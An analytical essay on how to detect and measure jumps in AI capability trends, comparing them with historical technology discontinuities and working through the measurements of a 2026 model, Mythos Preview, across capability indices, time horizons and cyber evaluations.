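Before a new model comes out, the analyst should choose the metrics and write down how to extend each trend, which models to include and how large a jump must be to count. Someone who has already seen a jump can still follow the remaining steps, but should treat the metric that revealed it as a reason to investigate and look for confirmation elsewhere.

The threshold should account for the number of metrics and how correlated they are. If several metrics share questions, the analyst can combine them first or simulate them together.

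The analyst should next check whether each test could have detected a jump. A test is most informative when both the old and the new model score in the middle, perhaps between 20% and 80%. The analyst should also look for faulty questions and leaked answers, and run both models with the same tools, number of attempts and budget. When an ability seems to appear suddenly, *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) also recommends using a continuous score, separating the questions by difficulty, varying the prompts and removing worked examples from them. If the jump disappears under continuous scoring, the analyst can still report when the model became able to finish the whole task.

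The model should then take a new test of the same skill, with unpublished questions. Running the old questions again would reduce random variation in the answers but would not correct for leaked questions or a badly chosen mix of difficulties. In the example of 40 independent metrics, suppose each has an independent repeat test, also with a 5% false-alarm rate. The chance that noise produces a jump on both tests for at least one metric is about 10%, compared with 87% for the first round alone.

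The final report should include every metric the analyst checked. "Six of 40 metrics jumped" could mean that the other 34 showed ordinary progress, or that 30 were saturated and only four could have shown a jump but didn't. The second result would be much stronger evidence of a broad advance, so the analyst should list the metrics that stayed on trend separately from those that could not have shown a jump.

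## Comparing AI jumps with jumps in physical technologies

AI Impacts meant its 38 historical trends to serve as a baseline for expectations about AI. Ten events in the collection clearly broke with an established trend and were each worth more than a century of earlier progress:

| Event | What it improved | Discontinuity |
|---|---|---|
| Pyramid of Djoser, about 2650 BC | Height of the tallest structure | About 8,500 years |
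| *Great Eastern*, 1858 | Ship size | About 400 years |
| First transatlantic telegraph, 1858 | Speed of a short message across the Atlantic | 2,085 years |
| Second transatlantic telegraph, 1866 | Speed of a short message across the Atlantic | 1,335 years |
| Paris Gun, 1918 | Altitude reached by an object | 227 years |
| First non-stop transatlantic flight, 1919 | Speed of crossing the Atlantic | 351 years |
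| George Washington Bridge, 1931 | Longest bridge span | 132 years |
| Nuclear weapons, 1945 | Explosive energy per kilogram | About 7,000 years |
| Intercontinental ballistic missile, 1957 | Speed of a military payload across the Atlantic | About 500 years |
| The superconductor YBa₂Cu₃O₇, 1987 | Highest temperature of superconduction | 140 years |

Five more developments were robust discontinuities of ten to a hundred years: the warship HMS *Warrior*, the Eiffel Tower, the Fairey Delta 2 aircraft, pellets shot into space in 1957, and the Burj Khalifa.

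AI Impacts started from about ninety suggested cases, some from a bounty or from questions on Facebook and Quora, and others from searching Google Images for abrupt graphs. It favoured cases that looked discontinuous and had easy-to-find data, so the collection probably overstates how often technologies jump.

Even if the cases were typical, it would be hard to turn them into odds for AI. On average, a trend had one large, robust discontinuity per thousand years, and 1.4% of its new data points were such discontinuities. Epoch AI's recent trend for the ECI is based on 13 records in 21 months. We would expect 0.002 large discontinuities among those records using the historical rate per year, or 0.18 using the rate per data point. These estimates differ by a factor of about a hundred because AI companies set records so often.

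The kind of metric also matters. The sixteen trends that tracked a product feature, such as a ship's size, averaged 4.6 substantial discontinuities each, while the six that tracked something closer to the product's purpose, such as the cotton a worker could clean in a day, averaged 0.3. A general capability index is meant to measure something closer to overall performance, which suggests it would show fewer jumps, but six trends are weak evidence.

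### Explosives, aircraft and particle accelerators

AI Impacts' *Effect of nuclear weapons on historic trends in explosives* compares explosives by how many kilograms of TNT would match one kilogram of each. Gunpowder was at about 0.5 in the year 800. Hexanitrobenzene, the strongest explosive before nuclear weapons, was at about 1.85 in 1942, so the figure had grown by 0.11% a year. Fat Man, a nuclear bomb, reached about 4,500 in 1945. At the earlier rate, that 2,400-fold increase would have taken about 6,800 years.

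*What's up with nuclear weapons?* (Grace, 2015), from AI Impacts, attributes the jump in explosive power to the difference between chemical and nuclear energy, rather than to the chain reaction's need for a critical mass of material. A kilogram of nuclear fuel typically holds about a hundred thousand times as much energy as a kilogram of chemical fuel, and no energy source falls within the three orders of magnitude between the richest chemical source and the poorest nuclear one. Moving from chemical to nuclear explosives therefore meant skipping that range. AI researchers have no table of training methods where they could look up such gaps, as physicists can for energy sources.

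The first non-stop flight across the Atlantic was a jump for a different reason. Aircraft had been getting faster since 1903, but they couldn't compete with ships on this route until they could fly about 1,600 miles. If the Wright brothers' first aircraft had had the range, its top speed of 30 miles per hour (about 26 knots) would have put it only about six years ahead of the ocean liners. The modified bomber that made the crossing in 1919 averaged 106 knots, compared with 26 for the fastest ships. Similarly, all-or-nothing scoring of long AI tasks can hide steady improvement until a system can finish them.

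AI Impacts' *Historic trends in particle accelerator performance* (2020) treats three metrics as exponential trends: particle energy, the energy available in a collision, and the Lorentz factor, which measures how strongly relativity affects a moving particle. None had a discontinuity of more than ten years' progress. But the researchers calculated all three from a single chart of accelerators, so they are closer to one example of smooth progress than to three. The collection's two AI trends, chess ratings and image recognition, had no ten-year discontinuity either.

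### What physical units leave open

Physical units such as the kilogram stay the same over time, but the size of a jump in explosives still depends on whether they are measured by the kilogram or by the dollar. Nuclear weapons were about 7,000 years ahead of the earlier trend per kilogram, but may have been no advance per dollar. In 2014 prices, TNT cost about $10,500 a ton in 1920. Building one more early atomic bomb cost about $16,800 for each ton of TNT it could replace, or $111,000 if the cost of the Manhattan Project is spread over the first nine bombs. The price comparison is rough because the TNT figure covers only the explosive material, while the bomb figures cover much more.

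Measuring a jump in years also requires choosing the shape of the trend. A straight line through the data for gunpowder and hexanitrobenzene would put Fat Man 3.8 million years early instead of 6,800, but the jump is enormous either way. The choice matters more for the *Great Eastern*, which was about 400 years early if ship sizes were growing exponentially, but only 11 or 13 years early if they followed the hyperbola that best fits the Royal Navy's ships. That hyperbola would have reached infinity about 11 or 13 years later, so no ship of that date, however large, could have been many more years ahead of it.

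Whether land speed records show a large jump depends on how the researcher divides their history. AI Impacts' *Historic trends in land speed records* reports no discontinuity of ten years or more when one straight line is fitted to the whole history, but discontinuities of 12, 13, 25 and 13 years when several shorter lines are fitted instead. Jet-propelled cars set all four of those records, though the first jet-propelled car did not set any of them.

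The same choice arises with the ECI, since Epoch AI gets paces from 6 to 15 points a year depending on how it divides the index's history. Suppose a new model beats a year-old record by 20 points. It is five months early at a pace of 14 points a year, a year and a half early at 8, and 2.3 years early at 6.

### Converting the thresholds

At 14 points a year, a ten-year discontinuity on the ECI is a jump of 140 points, plus 14 for each year since the previous record. A hundred-year discontinuity is 1,400 points. The scores in the data behind Epoch AI's September trend span 108 points, from 54 for a small 2023 model to 162.

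The benchmarks in the index could barely measure such a jump. Even on WeirdML, where scores rise slowly with capability, a gain of 140 points would take a model from 1% to 99.9%. On any test where the old record holder scored much higher than 1%, the new model would score so close to 100% that nobody could tell a gain of 140 points from a gain of 100.

With time horizons, the threshold becomes absurd. If horizons double every four months, ten years of progress is 30 doublings, or a factor of about a billion. The table starts from a horizon of one working week, roughly where the best models now stand, and counts 50 working weeks in a year. Except for the round figure of four months, the doubling times are estimates that METR made for different periods:

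| Doubling time | Doublings in ten years | Increase | Horizon after a ten-year jump |
|---|---|---|---|
| 196 days (since 2019) | 19 | 400,000 times | 8,000 working years |
| 131 days (since 2023) | 28 | 250 million times | 5 million working years |
| Four months | 30 | 1 billion times | 21 million working years |
| 89 days (since 2024) | 41 | 2 trillion times | 45 billion working years |

No one could time a person on such a task. The threshold is so high because a record has to bring ten years of progress at the previous pace, so the faster the pace, the larger the gain required. Artificial light has had both a very low threshold and a very high one. From antiquity to 1943, the record for intensity rose by about 0.4% a year, so a source only 4% more intense than the last could count as a ten-year discontinuity. In 1943 argon flashes raised the record 45-fold, which AI Impacts counts as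 roughly 1,000 years of progress. Over the next 65 years, mostly because of lasers, the record grew by an average of 90% a year. At that pace, a source has to be about 600 times as intense as the last to count as a ten-year discontinuity. Another 45-fold improvement would be worth only six years, and AI Impacts would not have recorded it.

When a trend is slow, even a trivial improvement can count as a large discontinuity. Beauvais Cathedral, in 1569, was only about two metres taller than the tallest structure then standing, but the formula puts it 138 years ahead of the trend. Researchers at AI Impacts used their judgement and did not label this case robust. They cannot use judgement to correct for a fast trend, because its jumps never reach the list of cases they review.

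The arithmetic therefore makes a ten-year discontinuity in AI almost impossible on these indices. The lack of one mostly reflects that AI advances faster than shipbuilding, and is weak evidence that it advances more smoothly.

### Ten years from a trend of two

Lowering the threshold would not solve a second problem, which is that most AI trends are too short to extend very far. The 13 records behind the ECI trend scatter around their line by about 1.2 points. If the true trend is straight, they determine its slope well enough that, ignoring errors in the scores, the line would be uncertain by only about 12 points in either direction ten years after the last record.

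But 21 months of data is too little to establish that the trend is straight. If the pace were rising by two points a year every year, the curve would stay within half a point of a straight line over those 21 months, and the scatter would hide the bend. Ten years after the end of the data, the curve would be 118 points above the line. If the pace were falling by the same amount, progress would stop after about six years, with the index only 39 points higher than at the end of the data. A jump of 140 points would therefore equal ten years of progress on the straight line and about six on the rising curve, while on the falling curve the index would never rise that far without the jump.

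Extending a short ECI trend has already produced a large error. The trend for models without reasoning, continued from September 2024, would have reached about 144 by June 2026, but the actual record was 162. The gap equals three years of progress at the old pace. In its April 2026 comparison of curves, Epoch AI tested predictions no more than 12 months ahead, which seems a sensible limit for a data series this short.

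AI Impacts met the same difficulty with AlexNet, the neural network that won an image-recognition contest in 2012. The group had only two years of earlier results to compare it with. It found that AlexNet was less than ten years ahead of the trend in those results, but a finding of more than ten years would have required extending a two-year trend by more than a decade.

### Other ways to state the size of a jump

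Several other measures avoid some of these problems. To compare them, suppose that the previous ECI record was exactly on trend and that two months later, in January 2027, a model beats it by 30 points. The usual formula gives a discontinuity of two years.

The superconductor from AI Impacts' list is a physical example. A superconductor carries electricity without resistance, but only below a certain temperature. The record for that temperature rose by an average of 0.41 kelvins a year from 1911 to 1986, when it stood at 35 kelvins. In 1987, YBa₂Cu₃O₇ raised it to 93 kelvins.

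| Yardstick | Superconductor | AI model | Question it answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Years of earlier progress | 140 years | 2 years | How early did the advance come? |
| Scatter around the trend | 20 times | 24 times | Could it be ordinary variation? |
| Length of the trend | 1.8 times | 0.9 times | How far does the estimate reach beyond the data? |
| Doublings | 1.4 | About 6, in time horizon | How many times larger is the quantity? |

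Relative to the scatter around their earlier trends, the two jumps are about equally surprising, although one is 70 times as long when measured in years. Five of the earlier superconductor records lie within a few kelvins of a straight line, with a typical miss of about three. The 1987 record is 61 kelvins above that line, about 20 times the typical miss. The imagined AI model is 28 points above a trend with a typical miss of 1.2, a ratio of about 23. That ratio is too high because it ignores errors in the scores. Epoch AI's 90% range for the next record allows for those errors and reaches about six points above the trend at the end of 2026. The imagined model would still be more than four times as far above the trend.

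Comparing a jump with the usual deviation from the trend is probably the best way to detect jumps in a fast series. AI Impacts did something similar for chess, where it singled out a jump of only four years because the rest of the record was so regular. But the comparison is a poor guide to importance, because in a series with almost no scatter, even a trivial improvement would be many times larger than the usual deviation.

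Dividing a jump's size in years by the length of its trend is more useful as a warning about extrapolation than as a measure of the jump. The superconductor's 140 years come from a 76-year trend, so the figure assumes that the old pace would have continued for almost twice as long as anyone had observed it. The ratio also depends on where the trend starts, and a later start gives a larger ratio. When the ratio is well above one, it would be safer to report that the jump exceeds all the progress in the record than to give an exact number of years.

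Counting doublings removes time from the calculation, which helps when the old pace is uncertain. The method requires a scale with a true zero, so it cannot be applied to ECI points. The table instead converts the points using Epoch AI's earlier estimate that five of them correspond to about one doubling of the time horizon. By that estimate, the model's horizon would go from one working week to 64 working weeks. Doublings are suited to comparing jumps within one series. A doubling of hours and a doubling of kelvins share only the arithmetic, so the table does not show that the AI jump is four times as large.

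A jump may also follow a surge in effort. The superconductor data don't measure effort, but the Manhattan Project cost about $26 billion in 2014 prices, mostly for factories and nuclear material. If earlier research on explosives had cost $100 million a year, the project would equal 260 years of spending at that rate. It produced 6,800 years of progress, about 26 times as much as the earlier research would have produced for the same money, so spending alone would not explain the jump.

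For AI, the natural measure of effort is compute. Epoch AI reports that compute capacity grew 2.6-fold in a year and that Anthropic's spending on compute is growing fourfold a year. If the imagined model took 20 times as much compute to train as its predecessor, that is 3.1 years of growth at the lower rate and 2.2 at the higher. Even so, the extra compute may not explain a two-year jump, because the old trend came from better methods as well as more compute. By Ho and colleagues' central estimate, a tenfold increase in compute adds about nine points, so a 20-fold increase would account for only 12 of the 30. Better methods, or something else, would have to explain the other 18. Comparing a jump with the growth in compute helps to show where the jump came from and whether others could repeat it by spending more.

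Governments and companies that have to prepare for a capability mainly need to know how much warning they have lost. The ballistic missile of 1957 was about 500 years ahead of the trend for carrying weapons across the Atlantic, but someone who followed rocket development could have predicted it. An unpowered missile has to travel extremely fast to cross an ocean, so once rockets had the range, the speed record was bound to jump. Someone whose forecast was based on rockets would therefore have lost far less than 500 years of warning.

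Suppose a company wants a safeguard in place before any model reaches the level of the imagined AI system. On the old trend, it has 26 months. Instead, a model reaches that level in two, so the company loses 24 months of warning. If the safeguard takes six months to build, it will be four months late, but if it takes one month, it will still be ready in time. A much smaller jump could be worse. If the level was seven months away and a model reached it in one, the company would lose only six months of warning, but the same six-month safeguard would be five months late.

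To use this yardstick, the company has to name the level in advance and know how long its preparations take. It also has to start counting when it learns of the model, which may be some time after the developer first has it.

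## One jump measured several ways

On 7 April 2026 Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview but, citing the model's hacking ability, gave access only to selected organisations that maintain important software. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for the model reports gains above the company's previous trend. Several groups measured the jump, and models released in the eight months since help to show what followed. The measurements range from no lead over the trend to a lead of ten months, all far below AI Impacts' ten-year threshold.

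### Anthropic's version of the index

Anthropic built the AECI by applying Epoch AI's method to about 300 models, mostly from Epoch AI's public data, and to hundreds of benchmarks, mostly its own. It fitted all the results together to put every model on one scale.

However, few models and tests connect the internal results to the public ones, which is why Anthropic warns against comparing AECI scores with public ECI scores. An error in that link would shift the scores of Claude models relative to those of other companies' models. It would have less effect on comparisons between Claude models run on the same internal tests, so the AECI is better for comparing new Claude models with earlier ones than with OpenAI's models.

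Most of the benchmarks were also too easy to place Mythos Preview precisely, and the error bars on its score were large. Anthropic worried most about the choice of benchmarks, since another reasonable selection could have made the model look stronger or weaker. As a check, it recalculated the index for each earlier release date using only the data available then, to see whether every new model had looked like a break in the trend when it came out.

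### Where to put the bend

To look for an acceleration, Anthropic kept only the models that had set a company record, fitted a line with one bend, and divided the later slope by the earlier one. It tried the bend at each of the three models before Mythos Preview. With the bend at Opus 4.5 (November 2025), the slope rose from 15.5 to 28.8 points a year, a ratio of 1.86. With the bend at Opus 4.6 (February 2026), it rose from 15.7 to 67.4 points a year, a ratio of 4.28.

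A single high score can produce either result. If the new model is L months ahead of the old line and the bend is G months before it, the model made G + L months of old progress in G months, so

slope ratio = 1 + L ÷ G

A lead of five months gives a ratio of 3.5 if the bend came two months before the announcement, but only 1.4 if it came a year before. The ratio also depends on the announcement date. If Anthropic had announced the same model two months later, the lead would have shrunk to three months, and the ratio measured from Opus 4.6 would have halved to about 1.8.

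### From points to months

When Anthropic released Opus 4.7 later in April, it reported that Mythos Preview was 5.8 points above a line through its earlier record-setting models. The line rose by 13.6 points a year, so the lead was 5.8 ÷ 13.6 = 0.43 years, or 5.1 months.

The larger slope ratio gives a jump that looks much bigger, partly because it includes the two months that passed. Two months at 4.28 times the old pace is 8.6 months of progress, or a lead of 6.6 months after subtracting those two. The remaining difference of a month and a half comes from the fitted lines. A pace of 67.4 points a year adds about 11 points in two months, while the two models look only about eight points apart on Anthropic's chart. A bent line can be steeper than the step between the models because it need not pass through Opus 4.6's actual score.

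The smaller ratio covers the 4.4 months since Opus 4.5. In that time Anthropic made progress that would have taken 8.2 months at the old pace, a lead of 3.8 months. The two ratios differ by a factor of 2.3, but the corresponding leads differ by only 2.8 months, so the lead is the safer figure to report for a single new model.

### One company or the whole industry

Epoch AI's table of public scores has no entry for Mythos Preview, so *How good is Mythos?*, an analysis from May 2026, estimated its score from the published benchmark results and Epoch AI's code. The estimate was 160.4 points, about one month ahead of the industry's trend, with a range from one month behind to 3.7 months ahead. Adding some benchmarks and replacing SWE-bench Verified with the less faulty SWE-bench Pro raised the estimate to 161.5 points and the lead to two months. Converting the AECI score directly gave 161 points.

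Much of the difference from Anthropic's five months comes from the comparison group. If the true score was 161, Mythos Preview beat Anthropic's previous record, 155.0 for Opus 4.6, by six points. Anthropic's best public score had been rising by about 14.7 points a year since Claude 3 Opus, so six points is worth 4.9 months. Two months had passed since the previous record, which leaves a lead of 2.9 months. But OpenAI's GPT-5.4 Pro had already reached 158.6 in March. Compared with that record and the industry's pace of 14 points a year, Mythos Preview was only one month early. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 Pro then scored 161.7 on 23 April, so Mythos Preview would have held the public record for 16 days.

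The release date is also awkward because other models are dated from general release, which Mythos Preview never had. Fable 5, a model of the same class, became generally available on 9 June with a score of 162.5, which put it about three weeks ahead of the industry trend.

### Hours, exploits and opinions

METR estimated the time horizon of an early version of Mythos Preview at 16 hours or more, with an interval from 8.5 to 55 hours. Opus 4.6 had a horizon of about 12 hours. At one doubling every 131 days, going from 12 to 16 hours takes 1.8 months. Two months had passed since Opus 4.6, so the central estimate shows no jump above this trend. The ends of the interval would put Mythos Preview four months behind the trend or 7.5 months ahead of it. The interval is wide because METR had too few long tasks to measure such a long horizon well.

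Tests of hacking ability disagree even more. Epoch AI's review in June put Mythos Preview about seven months ahead of trend in exploiting software flaws, but found it unclear how much better the model was at discovering them in practice. *How good is Mythos?* pooled several cyber tests and got a median lead of 0.75 months. Those tests cover a wider range of skills. One is reproducing known flaws from a description, on which Mythos Preview scored 83.1% and GPT-5.5 scored 81.8%.

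Both findings could be right if the largest gain was in writing exploits. In one of Anthropic's tests, models had to turn known crashes in the Firefox browser into working exploits, and Mythos Preview did far better than Opus 4.6. Almost all its successes used the same two bugs, but it stayed well ahead when Anthropic removed those bugs.

Mythos Preview was also the first model to finish AISI's simulated attack on a company network. It completed all 32 steps in three of ten attempts. Opus 4.6 never finished, but its best attempt reached step 28. Counting only completed attempts therefore makes the two models look further apart than they were.

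The model's largest lead on any benchmark was ten months, on SWE-bench Verified, where it scored 93.9%. This is also one of the least trustworthy results. Scores had barely moved for nearly a year, so even a modest gain produced a lead of many months. The score is also well above the ceiling of about 84% that OpenAI's audit implies. Anthropic concluded that memorised answers were not the main reason for the gain, but *How good is Mythos?* doubts this.

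Anthropic also asked technical staff how much more productive they were with Mythos Preview than with no AI. The geometric mean of their answers was about fourfold. Anthropic later described the survey as an informal, opt-in Slack poll with 130 responses. Staff chose from fixed options, and the question's example of a 1.25-times speed-up may have influenced their answers. METR (2026) had criticised an earlier Anthropic survey for its small sample, framing and coarse questions. Even a perfect survey couldn't measure the jump from Opus 4.6 by comparing Mythos Preview with no AI.

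| Measure | Compared with | Lead over trend | Range |
|---|---|---|---|
| AECI, distance above old line | Anthropic's models | 5.1 months | – |
| AECI, bend at Opus 4.6 | Anthropic's models | 6.6 months | – |
| AECI, bend at Opus 4.5 | Anthropic's models | 3.8 months | – |
| Estimated public ECI | Anthropic's models | 2.9 months | – |
| Estimated public ECI | All companies' models | 1 to 2 months | −1 to 4.5 months |
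| Time horizon | Opus 4.6 | None, at the 16-hour minimum | −4 to 7.5 months |
| Exploiting software flaws | Earlier trend | About 7 months | – |
| Pooled cyber tests | Public models | 0.75 months | 90th percentile of 2.6 months |
| SWE-bench Verified | Public models | 10 months | – |
| SWE-bench Pro | Public models | About 3 months | – |
| Humanity's Last Exam, an expert-level quiz | Public models | 1.2 months | – |
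| Staff survey | Working without AI | Fourfold productivity, not convertible to months | – |

The broad measures suggest that Mythos Preview was a clear jump for Anthropic and a small one for the industry.

### What later models showed

Opus 4.7 came out nine days after the announcement and scored only 1.0 point above Anthropic's old line, within the error bars. Mowshowitz, in *Opus 4.7 Part 1*, took this as a sign that Mythos Preview led because it was a larger model. The next Opus models did not quickly pass Mythos Preview either. Anthropic (2026) judged that Opus 4.8, released in May, did not advance the frontier beyond Mythos Preview. In its *System Card* (2026) for Opus 5, released in July, Anthropic judged that model no more capable overall than Fable 5.

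Opus 4.7 did not affect Anthropic's slope ratio, because the calculation includes only record-setting models. That rule makes sense for tracking the frontier, but it leaves out useful evidence about why the record rose.

METR then spent eleven weeks, from August to October, examining Anthropic's research. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that the team held about fifteen interviews and reviewed internal data on benchmarks, training compute and AI use. METR estimated that AECI scores had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95% interval from 1.5 to 2.8. Other reasonable methods gave estimates from 1.1 to 2.9.

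When METR included models from all developers, the ratio fell to 1.4. To explain the difference, METR suggested that the index may have understated Anthropic's earlier progress, or that Anthropic may tune its models less closely to benchmarks than other companies do. EconoTimes' *METR Finds Anthropic Benchmark Progress Accelerated 1.9-Fold Since October 2025* (2026) adds that overfitting to benchmarks or comparatively slow past growth could have made the Anthropic estimate too high.

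METR judged overall that progress had roughly doubled, but this applied only to well-specified tasks. Scripps News' *Anthropic is reportedly rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* (2026) summarised it as Anthropic developing its AI systems twice as quickly, which sounds much broader.

The uncertainty matters because Anthropic's safety threshold also involves a doubling. In August, Anthropic said in a public document that AI had not yet made its research twice as fast. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that METR calculated a ratio of 1.97 from an indicator in the private version of that document. A measurement this noisy cannot distinguish 1.97 from 2. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) says it is plausible that Anthropic's July models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold.

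### A jump, a steeper slope or both

METR's steeper trend can account for Mythos Preview without a separate jump. If Anthropic's pace rose to 1.9 times its old value in October 2025, the company would have gained 0.9 months on its old trend every month and been about 5.5 months ahead by early April. That is close to the 5.1 months that Anthropic's figures imply. But the steeper trend does not explain why Opus 4.7 was back on the old one.

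A single jump explains Opus 4.7 better, especially if the models came in different sizes, but it fits the later scores less well. If Anthropic had returned to its old pace after Mythos Preview, its lead over the old trend would have stayed at about five months. Lifland (2026), in *Seth Lifland's Shortform*, reports an AECI score of 179.4 for Fable 5.2, released in November. At the old pace of 13.6 points a year, starting from Claude 3.7 Sonnet's score of 140.5 in February 2025, the score would have been about 164. That puts Fable 5.2 about 14 months ahead of the old trend.

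*dprkay's Shortform* (dprkay, 2026) redrew METR's graph in several ways and found that a jump at Mythos Preview followed by a slope 1.63 times the old one also matched the data quite well. Leaving out the Mythos models gave an even steeper recent slope of 34.8 points a year, perhaps because the smaller models were catching up by learning from Mythos. There are too few models to choose confidently between these descriptions.

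Mowshowitz noted in early November that the public models alone could still support a jump with no change in slope, while internal models pointed to a lasting acceleration. Fable 5.2 has since weakened the case for a jump alone. Its public score of 174 was 11.5 points above that of Fable 5, released five months earlier, which is a rate of 27.5 points a year. Anthropic's best public score rose by 12.9 points a year from Claude 3 Opus to Sonnet 4.5, then 1.9 times as fast, by 24.4 points a year, from Sonnet 4.5 to Fable 5.2. This comparison uses none of Anthropic's private benchmarks. It combines scores from two versions of the index, but a revision of a point or so would make little difference.

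### What survives a different scale

The size of the jump and the doubling of the slope both depend on how the index spaces its scores. If each point above 155 represented half as much progress as a point below 155, much of Anthropic's acceleration would disappear. The AECI is particularly uncertain in that range because few benchmarks are hard enough to calibrate it.

Anthropic's gain on its competitors doesn't depend on the spacing. It shows up in how long other companies had already been at the level of each new Claude model, using Epoch AI's public scores and counting gaps of less than 0.2 points as ties:

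| Claude model | Release | ECI | First rival at that level | Anthropic's lag |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sonnet 4.5 | September 2025 | 146.9 | o3, April 2025 | 5.5 months |
| Opus 4.5 | November 2025 | 150.0 | GPT-5, August 2025 | 3.6 months |
| Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | 155.0 | GPT-5.2 Pro, December 2025 | 1.8 months |
| Fable 5 | June 2026 | 162.5 | None | None |

Anthropic led in June 2024 with Claude 3.5 Sonnet, then fell behind, then caught up. Anthropic took 8.3 months to get from Sonnet 4.5 to Fable 5, a gain that had taken the industry at least 13.8 months. Different benchmarks could change those dates, and a one-point error in a model's score could move its lag by about a month.

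This comparison shows only that Anthropic sped up relative to its rivals. The industry's frontier can advance at the same pace while the leading company changes, and a company can double its pace just by recovering from a slow period. Anyone citing an acceleration should therefore say whether one company or the whole frontier sped up.

### AI research or reinforcement learning

Anthropic gave several reasons in April for thinking that AI had not caused the jump. It interviewed the people behind the main advances, who said AI had not helped them significantly. Early reports that Mythos Preview had made major discoveries turned out to be exaggerated, and in some cases the model had reliably carried out a person's idea. Mythos Preview could not have sped up the research that produced it, so any help must have come from earlier, weaker models.

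A fourfold gain in productivity does not make research four times as fast, because researchers still need compute to test new ideas. Anthropic estimated that doubling the pace of progress would take roughly ten times as much uplift as its staff reported. Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, thought the reported uplift might already make progress 1.75 times as fast. So even if both accepted the survey, they would disagree about how close AI was to doubling the pace.

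By October, METR guessed that AI was responsible for about 80% of the current acceleration. It found no decisive evidence for this guess, and Anthropic's staff disagreed about AI's contribution. METR also thought that other factors had probably contributed to the gains of late 2025, so Anthropic could have been right about Mythos Preview in April. METR was confident that faster growth in training compute had not caused the acceleration.

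*Grendel1209's Shortform* (2026) cites data from OpenAI as evidence against a large AI contribution. OpenAI's researchers had increased their use of coding tools about tenfold since July, but the number of experiments per researcher had almost levelled off. If AI had doubled the pace of research at Anthropic, Grendel1209 would expect a large effect at OpenAI too. But limited compute could hold down the number of experiments even if AI helped researchers choose better ones.

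nostalgebraist's theory is that large-scale reinforcement learning doubled each company's pace once, OpenAI's in 2024 and Anthropic's in late 2025. This fits Anthropic's growing lag after mid-2024 and its later recovery. It also avoids having to explain two similar accelerations by two different causes.

The public scores support the timing better than the claim that both companies' slopes doubled. OpenAI's best score rose by only about three points from GPT-4 in March 2023 to GPT-4o in August 2024, and then, after o1-mini, by more than 15 points per year. GPT-4 was unusually strong for its time, so the slow growth that followed may not have been OpenAI's normal pace. Another difficulty for the theory is that Claude 3.7 Sonnet could already reason at length in February 2025 but did not start the acceleration. Perhaps Anthropic began training on a large enough scale only later.

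No capability index can identify the cause, since AI-assisted research and better reinforcement learning could produce the same scores. Anthropic's internal records could show who had the main ideas and whether the improvements came from reinforcement learning, but METR could not publish most of the evidence it found most informative. Future scores are a weaker test. A one-time gain from reinforcement learning should leave Anthropic's scores on a steeper but fairly straight line, while AI that keeps getting better at research could make the line steepen again. But a straight line wouldn't rule out a contribution from AI, because ideas may get harder to find as quickly as AI gets better at finding them.
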